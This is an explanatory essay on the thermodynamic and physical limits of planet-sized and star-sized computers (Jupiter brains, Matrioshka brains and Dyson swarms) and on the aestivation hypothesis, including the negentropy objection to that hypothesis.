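# Jupiter Brains, Matrioshka Brains and the Aestivation Hypothesis: How Much Could Planets, Stars and Galaxies Compute?

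## The physical limits on very large computers

A Jupiter brain is a hypothetical computer roughly the size of a planet. A Matrioshka brain is a larger one that would use nearly all of a star's light. The aestivation hypothesis proposes that old civilizations may already control whole superclusters of galaxies but lie dormant until the universe is colder and the same energy allows more computation. (To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season.) Nobody knows how to build such computers. The few people who have written about them ask what the known laws of physics would allow if a builder faced no other constraints. Their answers depend almost entirely on a few results about heat, energy and the speed of light.

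### Heat and the Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing a bit of information must release heat. Erasing means resetting the bit to 0 whatever its value was before. The least possible heat, called the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. At 3 K, close to the present temperature of empty space, it is a hundredth of that, so one joule could erase a hundred times as many bits.

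Erasing a bit produces heat because the laws of motion never carry two different states of an isolated system into the same state. Erasure sets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so the information about its earlier value has to go somewhere, as Seth Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). If it ends up in another readable bit, the computer has only moved it. If it ends up in something nobody can read, such as the jostling of molecules, the number of states the surroundings might be in doubles. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of that number, so the entropy of the surroundings rises by k ln 2, which at temperature T means adding kT ln 2 of heat.

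Refrigerating a chip does not lower the minimum total energy needed for an erasure below the room-temperature figure. An ideal refrigerator that moves heat from a chip at 3 K into a room at 300 K delivers 100 joules to the room for every joule it takes from the chip, which cancels the hundredfold saving from the lower temperature. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reported a superconducting memory bit that runs at an estimated five times the limit, but at −269 °C, where refrigeration uses up much of its advantage over ordinary chips.

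Ordinary chips are much further from the Landauer limit. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, estimate that one switch of a state-of-the-art transistor uses 30 to 50 × 10^-18 joules, roughly 10,000 to 17,000 times the limit at 300 K. They also doubt that conventional logic can reach the limit, because they estimate that a switch needs about 100 kT, or some 140 times the limit, to keep thermal noise from upsetting the result. An estimate that assumes erasure exactly at the Landauer limit is therefore a best case.

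### Reversible computation

Charles Bennett, also of IBM, distinguishes necessary from unnecessary erasures in a later review, *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2003). Erasing a truly random bit moves entropy from the bit to its surroundings without increasing the total. In an ordinary computation, though, the input and the program determine the value of every bit, so erasing one creates new entropy for no gain. An adder that takes in 2 and 2 and puts out 4 throws away information, because 1 and 3 would have given the same output.

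Landauer had considered a machine that keeps a record of every step so as never to discard anything. The record soon fills the memory, and clearing it brings the heat back. Bennett found the way out in 1973:

1. Run the program forward and save each intermediate result in blank memory, so that every step can be undone.
2. Copy the answer into a separate blank register.
3. Run the program backward. This undoes the steps one at a time and leaves the working memory blank again.

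At the end, the machine holds its input and the answer, and it has erased nothing. Copying onto a blank register is allowed because it can be exactly reversed. If y starts at zero, the step y := y + x makes the copy and y := y − x removes it. The simplest version takes twice as long as the ordinary program, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), and it needs memory for all the intermediate results. But according to Bennett's review, a reversible program need not use much more time or memory than the original.

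Reversible computation has no minimum heat per step, but faster steps give off more heat. In the physical models that Bennett favours, random thermal motion carries the computation along and a weak push gives it a direction. The heat per step is proportional to the push, and it falls towards zero as the machine slows down. Spreading the work over more, slower machines therefore reduces the total heat. Ten machines running at a tenth of full speed do as much work as one at full speed and give off a tenth of the heat.

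However, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that if errors occur at a steady rate, a slower step gives them more time to accumulate. The entropy produced by an operation lasting a time t then has the form a/t + bt, where the first term comes from friction and the second from errors. This is smallest at t = √(a/b), so slowing down beyond that point increases the entropy produced.

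Errors are also one of the two reasons why a machine cannot entirely avoid erasing bits. Noise occasionally flips a bit. An error-correcting code can restore it, but this leaves the machine with a random record of which bit was wrong. Running the program backward cannot remove the record, because the program did not produce it. The machine can store the record in spare memory for a while, but it must erase the record to reuse that memory. Lloyd gives the resulting heat as εkT ln 2 watts for a machine that makes ε errors a second.

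The other reason is that a machine that keeps storing new answers keeps needing blank memory. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković note in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), the paper that set out the aestivation hypothesis, that preparing N blank bits takes at least N times the Landauer limit. They expect error rates in cold, heavy storage to be very low but not zero, so even a civilization at the limits of physics has to keep erasing and eventually runs out of energy. How low the error rate could go is unclear. Bennett wrote in his 2003 review that the thermodynamics of error correction "appears to be in its infancy". Erasures are therefore the natural quantity to count for very large machines, and the number of operations each erasure supports is mostly a guess.

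Reversible hardware exists only as test chips. In August 2025, one of them, Ice River, made by the London company Vaire Computing, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen earlier and current programs that built such energy-recycling chips, none of which reached commercial complexity.

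### Cooling

A machine in space has to radiate its heat away, and a surface at temperature T radiates at most σT^4 watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. At 300 K that is about 460 watts. At 3 K it is a hundred million times less, and the machine also absorbs background radiation at about 2.7 K, which cancels about two thirds of what it emits. A 3 K computer that gave off one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, would need a radiator larger than the Earth's surface.

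Running a computer colder therefore saves energy but makes it much slower. Cooling it from 300 K to 3 K reduces the heat per erasure by a factor of 100, but reduces the heat that each square metre of radiator can shed by a factor of 100 million. The colder machine can therefore perform only a millionth as many erasures per second per square metre of radiator.

Larger computers are harder to cool, because heat production grows with volume and radiation only with surface area. For a ball of radius R and surface temperature T that produces P watts in every cubic metre, the two balance at R = 3σT^4/P. In his blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the aestivation paper, calculates that even at 3,600 K, about where molecular matter melts, a planet-sized ball can produce only 1 to 10 watts per cubic metre. He estimates that a present-day processor produces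 roughly 100 million watts per cubic metre.

Sandberg then allows the same 1 to 10 watts per cubic metre to a planet at 3 K and gets a ceiling of 8 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^23 erasures per cubic metre per second. By his own formula, a 3 K planet can radiate only about 2 × 10^-12 watts per cubic metre from its surface, so reaching this ceiling would require enormous separate radiators. He does discuss such radiators, with pumped coolant to carry the heat out to them. Without them, the ceiling would be about a trillion times lower. The erasure rates in the post are also about 2.3 times too high, apparently because he used the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural one, but this error is minor by comparison.

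### Signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least 2R/c to cross a ball of radius R. For a planet of 6,000 km radius, slightly smaller than the Earth, this is 0.04 seconds. Crossing the orbit of Mercury takes a little over six minutes.

Such delays matter more the faster the parts run. Signals take between a few milliseconds and a tenth of a second to cross a human brain, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so communication and local processing take roughly similar amounts of time. A chip with a one-nanosecond cycle completes 40 million cycles while a message crosses the planet. If all the parts had to stay in step, a planet-sized machine could run at only about 25 cycles a second, and a machine with one-nanosecond cycles could have a radius of at most about 15 cm.

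A large computer does not have to work in step. Sandberg's alternative is a hierarchy of small, fast subsystems that exchange messages on slower timescales, much as computers on the Web do. Such a machine can be any size, but it suits tasks that divide into nearly independent pieces. Cooling adds to the delays, because coolant pipes take up space and push the processors further apart. Distance matters less for slow reversible processors.

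### Energy and speed

The largest energy source near any planet is its star, and the standard proposal for tapping it is the Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed it in 1960 as something astronomers might look for, since the collectors would re-emit the star's energy as infrared radiation. He had in mind a loose swarm of objects on separate orbits, and considered a solid shell mechanically impossible. A Dyson sphere around the Sun would collect about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, nearly 20 trillion times the roughly 2 × 10^13 watts that humanity now uses, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026).

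Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a distinguishably different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A logical operation needs such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd applied this limit to one kilogram of matter, counting all of its mass as energy through E = mc², and got 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

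The machine must contain the energy in this formula but need not use it up. As Lloyd explains, a logic gate can borrow energy from a store such as a battery, perform the operation and return it. The bound therefore does not determine how much heat the computer releases, which depends on erasures and errors. Lloyd's one-kilogram machine, in a one-litre box, would run so fast that it would have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations to avoid overheating. Even then, about 4 × 10^26 watts would have to pass through the box, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly. It would also have to hold together, whereas a kilogram of matter converted wholly to energy would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. For ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus, his estimate falls to about 10^40 operations per second.

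### Dates of the proposals

The term "Jupiter brain" dates from the early 1990s. In a comment under his post, Sandberg recalls that he and others discussed such machines at that time on the Extropians mailing list, an online forum for futurists. Robert Bradbury developed the idea of the Matrioshka brain, a nest of Dyson spheres in which each layer runs on the waste heat of the one inside it, between 1997 and 2004. Sandberg's study of planet-sized computers appeared in 1999. The online version of the aestivation paper is dated May 2017, although Bennett and colleagues cite the journal version as 2016. Bennett and colleagues' reply appeared in February 2019.

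## Planet-sized and star-sized computers: Jupiter brains and Matrioshka brains

A Jupiter brain is a single compact body, while a Matrioshka brain consists of many separate computers that orbit a star in nested shells. Robert Bradbury proposed the Matrioshka brain as a correction of the Jupiter brain. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), a message to the Extropians mailing list, he wrote that "J-Brains are an obsolete concept at this point." A compact machine has shorter signal delays, but a dispersed one gets far more power and has far more surface for radiating heat.

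### Sandberg's Zeus

The idea of turning Jupiter into a computer is older than any detailed design. In *Meme trace*, Sandberg (1999) says he thinks it goes back to Keith Henson, who imagined using the planet's mass to run copies of himself. Sandberg guesses that the novelist Olaf Stapledon was the first to suggest a planet-sized mind.

Sandberg (1999), in *The physics of information processing superobjects*, described a machine he named Zeus, a nearly solid ball of diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 km, about 1.4 times the Earth's. intechcompany's *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021) gives the diameter as 18,000 km and the mass as 1.8 Earths. This is consistent with Sandberg's radius, since a ball of that size with the density of diamond has a mass of about 1.1 × 10^25 kg. If 9,000 km were the diameter, Zeus would have only about a fifth of the Earth's mass.

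Only the outermost 1.35 km of the ball computes or stores anything. This layer consists mainly of molecular memory and reversible circuits made from quantum dots, specks of semiconductor small enough to hold single electrons. Optical links fill the rest, over 99.9 percent of the volume. A shield around the ball keeps out radiation and carries the radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply the power. Sandberg suggests taking the carbon from the cores of gas giants or from a star.

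The links need so much room even though Sandberg assumes a sparse network, in which only 1 percent of links are long and most messages travel in several hops. In a ball of radius R, a long link is roughly R long. If every processor needs a fixed number of long links, N processors need a volume of wiring proportional to N × R. The ball's volume is proportional to R³, so N can grow only as R², and doubling the radius allows only four times as many processors. The processors then fill a layer whose thickness does not depend on the planet's size. The radiating surface also grows as R², so a thin outer layer suits both the cooling and the wiring. Sandberg calls this the cortex model.

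Gravity may also be a problem. The pressure at the centre of Zeus would be about 140 billion pascals, roughly the pressure at the edge of the Earth's core. Solid diamond withstands this pressure in laboratory presses, but hollow channels for light or coolant might well collapse.

### The largest solid computer

Heat sets a tighter limit. Sandberg's later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, applies the formula for the radius of the largest ball that can cool by radiation alone, R = 3σT⁴/P, to several kinds of hardware. At 3,600 K, where molecular matter melts, R is roughly 29,000 km divided by P, the heat output in watts per cubic metre. The table lists Sandberg's radii, along with those the same formula gives at room temperature.

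| Hardware | Heat (W per m³) | Largest radius at 3,600 K | Largest radius at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day processor | 10^8 | 29 cm | 0.014 mm |
| Human brain | 1.4 × 10^4 | 2 km | 10 cm |
| Quantum-dot logic at full speed | 6.2 × 10^4 | 470 m | 2 cm |
| Quantum-dot logic at 3% speed | 62 | 470 km | 22 m |

The 10 cm radius for brain tissue at 300 K is close to the size of a human head, which suggests the formula is sensible. The larger radii depend on computers that work at white heat, and nobody has a design for one.

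The last two rows show why Sandberg favours slow reversible logic. Its heat output falls with the square of its speed, so running at 3 percent of full speed cuts the heat about a thousandfold and allows a radius a thousand times larger. The larger ball needs a billion times as much material and has room for proportionally more processors. Each does 3 percent as much work, so the whole machine performs about 30 million times as many operations per second.

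Pumped coolant allows larger machines, but the pipes take up space. Sandberg models a ball of 1 km radius with a coolant about as good as liquid metal. Quantum-dot processors running at full speed could fill only about 0.5 percent of it. (The post gives 0.1 percent, but its equation yields the higher figure.) At 3 percent of full speed, they could fill 86 percent. In a ball of 1,000 km radius, they could fill only 0.5 percent even at the slower speed. The coolant also has to carry its heat to a radiator. Sandberg concludes that any planet-sized system would have to use reversible computing or consist mostly of passive storage, and that asteroid-sized computers would be "far easier".

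Zeus fits that conclusion only if it runs very slowly. If quantum-dot logic filled the whole 1.35 km layer and ran at full speed, every square metre of the surface would have to radiate 83 million watts. That would require a surface temperature of about 6,200 K, higher than the Sun's. Keeping the surface at 300 K would limit the circuits to about 0.2 percent of full speed. Radiators much larger than the planet would let them run faster.

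Some well-known estimates for planet-sized computers leave out heat. *Jupiter brain substrate*, a message from May 1999, uses the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's work on molecular computers to estimate that such computers, filling a tenth of a planet 100,000 km across, could reach 10^43 MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10^49 instructions per second. At 300 K, the planet could radiate away the heat from only about 5 × 10^39 erasures per second, so it would have to run over a billion instructions per erasure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on whether we live in a computer simulation puts a planet-sized computer at 10^42 operations per second, according to intechcompany. To reach that speed at 300 K, a planet the size of Zeus would have to perform about 6,000 operations per erasure. Both speeds are possible only if the computer's logic is almost entirely reversible.

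### Bradbury's nested shells

Bradbury had two objections to a solid planet-sized machine. It could not use all of a star's power without melting, and friction in the coolant would waste much of the energy it did use. A simple calculation confirms the first objection. To radiate the Sun's whole output, a body the size of Jupiter would need a surface temperature of about 18,000 K. At 300 K, it could radiate less than a ten-millionth of that output.

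Spreading the computers around the star removes this limit. In a Matrioshka brain, the innermost shell absorbs starlight, computes with it and radiates the same amount of energy outward, because energy used for computing ends up as heat. The next shell does the same with that heat, at a lower temperature. Bradbury expected a single shell to use about 30 percent of the star's energy, and a nest of shells to use 80 to 90 percent.

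He would build each layer from whatever material computes best at its temperature, which would also make better use of the mix of elements in a solar system. Messages would travel mostly inward, where distances are shorter. He considered filling the shells with small Jupiter brains, but each one would heat its neighbours. At some point the burden of shielding and cooling them would outweigh the benefit of shorter delays. He accepted that a Jupiter brain might be the fastest machine for a limited set of problems.

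In his longer manuscript on the design, Bradbury assumed about 10^26 watts of power and 10^26 kg of building material, about 17 times the mass of the Earth. The plan depends on nanoassembly, the automated construction of objects from molecular parts. He expected this by 2010–2015, but it has not arrived.

Bradbury put the capacity of a Matrioshka brain at 10^15 to 10^16 times that of the entire human population. Converting this to operations per second requires a figure for one human brain, and his manuscript gives two. The factors he multiplies come to 3 × 10^15 operations per second, but he states the result as 300 trillion, a tenth of that. With the larger figure and the 1999 population of six billion, the machine would perform 2 × 10^40 to 2 × 10^41 operations per second.

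Bradbury's figure is modest for a machine with so much power. The Sun's output would supply 2 × 10^-15 to 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, enough for roughly 50 to 500 switches of a present-day transistor, so the figure doesn't require reversible logic, unlike the estimates for planets. Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017), in *Matrioshka Brain*, give an even lower estimate of 9 × 10^18 times the speed of the Sunway TaihuLight, then the fastest supercomputer, or about 10^36 operations per second. If the machine used all of the Sun's output, it would be no more efficient than supercomputers of that time.

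### Radius, temperature and speed

A shell that radiates the Sun's full output L at temperature T must have a radius of √(L/4πσT⁴), and at the Landauer limit it can perform L/(kT ln 2) erasures per second. Halving the temperature therefore quadruples the radius but only doubles the erasure rate. The table shows the results for four temperatures, with distances in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The values in the last column are for Bradbury's 10^26 kg spread evenly over a single shell.

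| Temperature | Radius | Time for light to cross | Erasures per second | Mass per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 AU | 2.6 minutes | 4 × 10^46 | 15 tonnes |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 29 minutes | 1.3 × 10^47 | 120 kg |
| 100 K | 15 AU | 4 hours | 4 × 10^47 | 1.5 kg |
| 30 K | 170 AU | 2 days | 1.3 × 10^48 | 12 g |

Running at 30 K instead of 300 K allows ten times as many erasures but requires ten thousand times the area. That would leave 12 grams of material per square metre, about a seventh of the weight of printing paper, for collectors, processors, radiators and steering.

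The final stage of Bradbury's plan has an outer radius of 5 AU and a temperature below 30 K, which is impossible around the present Sun. A sphere of that size at 30 K radiates only about 3 × 10^23 watts, roughly a thousandth of the Sun's output. Bradbury also planned to remove mass from the star, which might make the design possible, since stars with a tenth of the Sun's mass are about a thousand times fainter. The finished machine would perform about 10^45 erasures per second, less than 1 percent of what a 300 K shell around today's Sun could do. But each joule would allow ten times as many erasures, and the star's fuel would last far longer.

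### Whether nesting helps

The table treats the Matrioshka brain as a single shell. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2023) found that the inner shells add nothing if the computers are ideal.

Wright treats each shell as a machine that takes in radiation at one temperature and gives it off at a lower one. He assumes optical circulators, devices that send light along different paths depending on its direction, so that the shells do not heat the star or one another. The greatest number of erasures per second is then

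r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*),

where T* is the temperature of the star's surface, about 5,800 K for the Sun. The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of the incoming energy that any engine could turn into work. The 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy per joule than heat that flows into surroundings at the same temperature. At 300 K the two factors together raise the figure in the table by about a quarter.

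If an inner shell at temperature T₁ sits inside an outer one at T₂, then, apart from constants, the inner shell performs 1/T₁ − 1/T* erasures and the outer one 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The total is 1/T₂ − 1/T*, the same as the outer shell would have achieved alone. The star's light can absorb a fixed amount of entropy as it cools to T₂, and the inner shell uses up some of that amount before the light reaches the outer one. In Wright's model of less than ideal engines, an inner shell reduces the total, because each extra conversion creates entropy that does not come from computing.

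This undercuts Bradbury's comparison of 30 percent with 80 to 90 percent. An ideal single shell about 1 AU from a Sun-like star already turns 95 percent of the energy into work, by Wright's formula. Poor collectors would convert less, but adding shells would not make up for that loss at the Landauer limit.

If an operation takes the same energy at every temperature, however, the same joules can do useful work in one shell after another. Wright calculates that five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K could together perform work equal to 3.56 times the star's output. The total can exceed the star's output because each shell uses the heat that the last one gave off. An infinite number of shells between 1,000 K and 10 K would reach only 5.4 times.

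For computers of this kind, adding a second shell also provides much more work for little extra area. A single shell at 300 K does work equal to 0.95 times the star's output. Adding an inner shell at 1,000 K, with less than 1 percent of the outer shell's area, raises the total to 1.53 times. Bradbury's design therefore makes sense for computers whose energy use does not fall as they get colder.

Mamaluy and colleagues expect conventional logic to need at least about 100 kT per switch, a minimum that falls in proportion to temperature. If future chips reach it, one cold shell would again do as well as a nest, even though the chips would still be well above the Landauer limit.

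Wright also doubts that large cold shells are worth their material. If mass grows with area, the number of erasures grows only as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass adds about 20 percent. In the table, the 1,000 K shell has under 1 percent of the area of the 300 K shell but performs 30 percent as many erasures. A builder with too little material to enclose the star would do best to place the material as close in as it can survive, because the stronger light more than makes up for the lower efficiency. For general work, Wright's formula gives a best distance of only about 1.6 times the star's radius, where most materials would melt.

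This advice assumes that the builders need to use mass sparingly. Bradbury assumed that they would use all the suitable material in the solar system, in which case a larger, colder shell still allows more erasures, though not many more per kilogram. Wright's argument against nesting holds under both assumptions.

A real machine would be a swarm, not a rigid shell. If its members follow random orbits, they sometimes shade each other and sometimes leave gaps. Wright finds that for computing, the best swarm orbits at about 70 percent of the radius of a complete shell with the same area. At that distance, it has enough collectors to cover the sphere twice, but about 14 percent of the light still escapes. Such a swarm may not last. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) discusses work by the astronomer Brian Lacki on the limited lifetimes of swarms with very many members. Collisions are the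 obvious danger, and a Matrioshka brain meant to run for billions of years would have to keep steering or replacing its parts.

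## Whether energy buys more computation in a colder universe

A colder computer can erase more bits per joule, but no computer can cool itself by radiation below the temperature of the cosmic background. That temperature falls as space expands, so the aestivation hypothesis assumes that a civilization can multiply its computation by storing its energy and waiting.

### Earlier versions of the idea

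Freeman Dyson proposed something similar in 1979, in a paper on whether life could last forever. A civilization would hibernate for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled, and so do an unlimited amount of computing with a limited supply of energy. If it spends half of its remaining energy each time it wakes, then sleeps until the temperature has halved, each waking period has half the energy of the last, but each erasure also takes half as much. The civilization can therefore perform the same number of erasures each time it wakes, and it can wake an unlimited number of times.

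Dyson's argument works only if the temperature keeps falling. He wrote two decades before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Acceleration surrounds every observer with a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach them. The horizon gives off extremely faint radiation at a constant temperature, the de Sitter temperature. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman raised this objection to Dyson in 2000. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) agree that a civilization with finite resources cannot keep correcting errors forever at a temperature above zero.

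Milan Ćirković, later a co-author of the aestivation paper, had by then helped to work out what the floor implies. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, give the most information a civilization can process as

I = ΔE/(kT ln 2),

which is its usable energy divided by the Landauer limit. Converting the mass of the Sun entirely into energy would pay for about 7 × 10^69 bits at today's background temperature. They calculated that the background would reach the de Sitter temperature in about 1.14 trillion years, but warned that this date was much too early. Other sources of radiation will by then outshine the background, and they expected the real cooling to take many orders of magnitude longer.

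### The factor of 10^30

Sandberg and colleagues turned this into an argument for waiting:

1. Even a reversible computer has to erase some bits, and the least energy this takes is proportional to the temperature of the coldest surroundings available.
2. The background temperature falls exponentially, as T₀e^(−Ht), where T₀ is its present value and H is the rate at which space expands. It halves roughly every 10 billion years.
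3. It stops falling at the de Sitter temperature, which they put at 2.67 × 10^-30 K, after about 1.4 trillion years.
4. A joule saved until then pays for about 10^30 times as many erasures as a joule spent today.

Their date is somewhat later than the one their own formula gives, which is about 1.0 trillion years for the expansion rate that corresponds to a floor of 2.67 × 10^-30 K. The difference hardly affects the argument.

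With a multiplier this large, how long a civilization waits matters much more than how much territory it holds. The energy in the Earth's mass, used at the floor temperature, would allow about a hundred times as many erasures as the energy in the mass of the whole observable universe used today. Computing throughout the cooling does not help, because the energy used in the early years is largely wasted. The floor also gives the civilization a reason to stop waiting, because if the temperature fell forever, it would always do better to wait a little longer and might never compute anything.

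### The machine's own heat

A computer that uses energy warms itself above its surroundings. Sandberg and colleagues treat a civilization as a perfectly black sphere of radius r that gives off power P, and get a temperature of

T = [P/(4πσr²) + T_dS⁴]^(1/4),

where T_dS is the de Sitter temperature. Their example is a supercluster with a radius of 50 megaparsecs, about 160 million light years. Using a single watt would keep the whole of it at 2.8 × 10^-11 K, ten billion billion times warmer than the floor.

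Using the same energy more slowly therefore allows more erasures, but the total rises only as the fourth root of the time taken, so taking ten times as long yields 78 percent more. Sandberg and colleagues describe three ways to use the mass of a supercluster. The durations and totals below follow from an energy supply equal to about 2 × 10^45 kg of matter, the amount their figures imply.

| Working temperature | Power | Duration | Erasures | Gain over 3 K |
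|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 5.7 × 10^21 W | 10^33 years | 10^90 | 400,000 |
| 10^-8 K | 10^10 W | 5.7 × 10^44 years | 10^93 | 300 million |
| Near 10^-30 K | About 10^-75 W | About 10^130 years | 10^115 | About 10^30 |

The first case is a civilization that finishes computing before its matter falls apart. Some theories predict that protons eventually decay, which would destroy all ordinary matter, and Sandberg and colleagues assume that this happens after 10^33 years. They give the civilization's total as 10^80 erasures, but their figures for power, duration and temperature give about 2 × 10^90, so 10^80 is probably a misprint.

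The deadline cuts the gain from 10^30 to about 400,000. The paper elsewhere gives a date of 10^34 years or later for proton decay, but using that date raises the gain only to about 700,000. The floor of 10^-30 K hardly matters to such a civilization, since its own heat keeps it far warmer. It also has no reason to wait a trillion years, because the background will fall to 7.6 × 10^-6 K in less than 200 billion years.

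Sandberg and colleagues call the second case more realistic. At about 10^-8 K, the main source of storage errors changes from heat to quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to cross, so cooling the memory further would no longer make it more reliable. But this civilization would have to run for more than ten billion times as long as protons last, even by the later date. It would need a computer made of something other than ordinary matter, and Sandberg and colleagues do not propose one.

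In the third case, the supercluster would need about 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from each erased bit. Even this is optimistic, because the formula for radiated heat applies only to bodies much larger than the wavelengths they emit. A body that is small compared with the wavelength radiates far less than the formula predicts. At the de Sitter temperature, the typical wavelength is over 100 billion light years, several hundred times the width of the supercluster. No machine in the paper could therefore plausibly achieve the full factor of 10^30, which is best read as the ratio of two temperatures.

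A gain of 400,000 would still be a strong reason to wait, though it too depends on favourable assumptions. The radiating sphere would be over 300 million light years across. One percent of the supercluster's 2 × 10^45 kg, spread over the sphere as carbon, would form a layer about one atom thick. The formula also leaves out every outside source of heat except the horizon, although Sandberg and colleagues note that some stars will still be shining when the background reaches its lowest temperature.

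One proposed alternative to waiting is to radiate waste heat into a large black hole, which is already far colder than the background. A hole with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-17 K, which the background will not reach for another 520 billion years. But such a hole would cover only a very small part of the sky. Sending the first civilization's power into just one hole as thermal radiation would require a radiator at about 3 K, so the civilization would gain nothing over using the present background.

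### Negentropy

The main objection to the hypothesis concerns the first step of its argument and is older than the paper. In June 2014 the economist Robin Hanson told Sandberg on the Extropians mailing list that the resource a civilization really stores is negentropy, the amount by which its matter falls short of maximum entropy. Energy is conserved, so nobody uses it up. Sandberg (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, accepted that a bit could be erased without spending energy, by moving its entropy into a store of another conserved quantity such as angular momentum. But he asked how anyone could reversibly dump a bit into the cosmic background radiation.

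Hanson (2014), in a reply under the same title, argued that erasing a bit amounts to swapping it for a known bit from a store of negentropy, which works like a large memory full of zeros. He argued that expansion does not change the maximum entropy of a region, so there is less obvious reason to wait. He thought the strongest limits on timing would come from huge black holes, which usually provide the most entropy but take a long time to build and exploit.

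One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error, whatever the background temperature of the universe. The aestivation paper briefly acknowledges that a store of negentropy could be used to erase bits, but says that making one presumably takes work "unless it can be found naturally untapped". Bennett and colleagues, including Hanson, replied in 2019 that the universe is full of untapped negentropy, since stars are hotter than planets and gas clouds contain unburned nuclear fuel.

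The original argument did not distinguish a heat bath from a reservoir. A heat bath, such as the cosmic background, is effectively infinite, and its temperature changes independently of what the civilization does. A reservoir is a finite store that the civilization controls, such as a battery, a planet or a tank of gas.

Bennett and colleagues first built a model in which the 2017 conclusion is correct, to see where the disagreement lies. It has a memory full of random bits, a cooling bath, a machine that erases bits, and a reservoir that can supply a lot of work but cannot take in any entropy. The memory's entropy then has to go into the bath at the Landauer limit, so the same amount of work erases more bits once the bath is colder. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized his argument fairly, although he and his co-authors did not endorse the model.

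Real reservoirs can absorb entropy. Suppose one half of a body with total heat capacity C is at 500 K and the other half is at 100 K. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can power the erasing machine, and the entropy from the memory ends up in the cooler half. The process stops when both halves reach 300 K. By then the machine has erased about 0.29 × C/(k ln 2) bits, regardless of the background temperature. For a kilogram of rock, that is about 3 × 10^25 bits.

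### When waiting pays

Once the body is at 300 K throughout, it can do no more work by itself. It can still power erasures by letting heat flow into a colder bath. For a reservoir at temperature T_R and a bath at T, Bennett and colleagues find a maximum of

N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

The first term is the heat divided by the bath temperature. The other two terms account for the heat that stays in the body and for the engine's falling efficiency as the body cools. With the bath at 3 K, the 300 K body yields about 94 units of C/(k ln 2). At 0.03 K, which the background will reach in roughly 65 billion years, it yields about 9,990. Waiting until then increases the yield more than a hundredfold, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed.

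The table compares four ways to use the body that started at 500 K and 100 K, in the same units.

| Strategy | Before the bath reaches 0.03 K | At 0.03 K | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing until the bath is at 0.03 K | 0 | 9,990.1 | 9,990.1 |
| Use up the internal difference now and keep the heat | 0.3 | 9,989.8 | 9,990.1 |
| Also run the body down to 3 K now, then wait | 94.7 | 94.4 | 189.1 |
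| Also run it down to 3 K now, then follow the bath down | 94.7 | 0 | 94.7 |

The first two totals are equal. Each bit erased early reduces the number that can be erased later by exactly one, so the civilization loses nothing by being active now. In the blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson says that it can use the negentropy around it "without any penalty for early withdrawal". It loses computation only if it lets heat escape into the background too soon, which in this example forfeits at least about 98 percent of the total.

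The last strategy fails because tiny temperature differences yield very little. Each time the bath cools by 1 percent, the body yields only about 0.00005 units. The roughly 460 steps from 3 K to 0.03 K add up to about 0.02 units, and smaller steps would make the total even lower.

According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilization therefore has a reason to delay only if it meets two conditions. It must control all the matter it can reach well enough to prevent heat from flowing wastefully within that matter or into the background. It must also have used up all the differences inside that matter, so that everything is at one temperature. The universe today is far from this state.

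Even then, they argue, it could postpone the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large insulated box. The radiation inside becomes another reservoir. The civilization can pump entropy into it and later reverse the process, which it could not do with radiation that had escaped into space. It can keep building boxes until it runs out of matter for them.

Such boxes would have to be enormous, because a cubic metre of today's background radiation contains only about 2 billion bits of entropy. A box would need nearly a thousand times the Earth's volume to absorb the energy from fusing one gram of hydrogen without its temperature more than doubling. The argument is thermodynamically sound, but building such boxes would be hardly more practical for a civilization than building a radiator the size of a supercluster.

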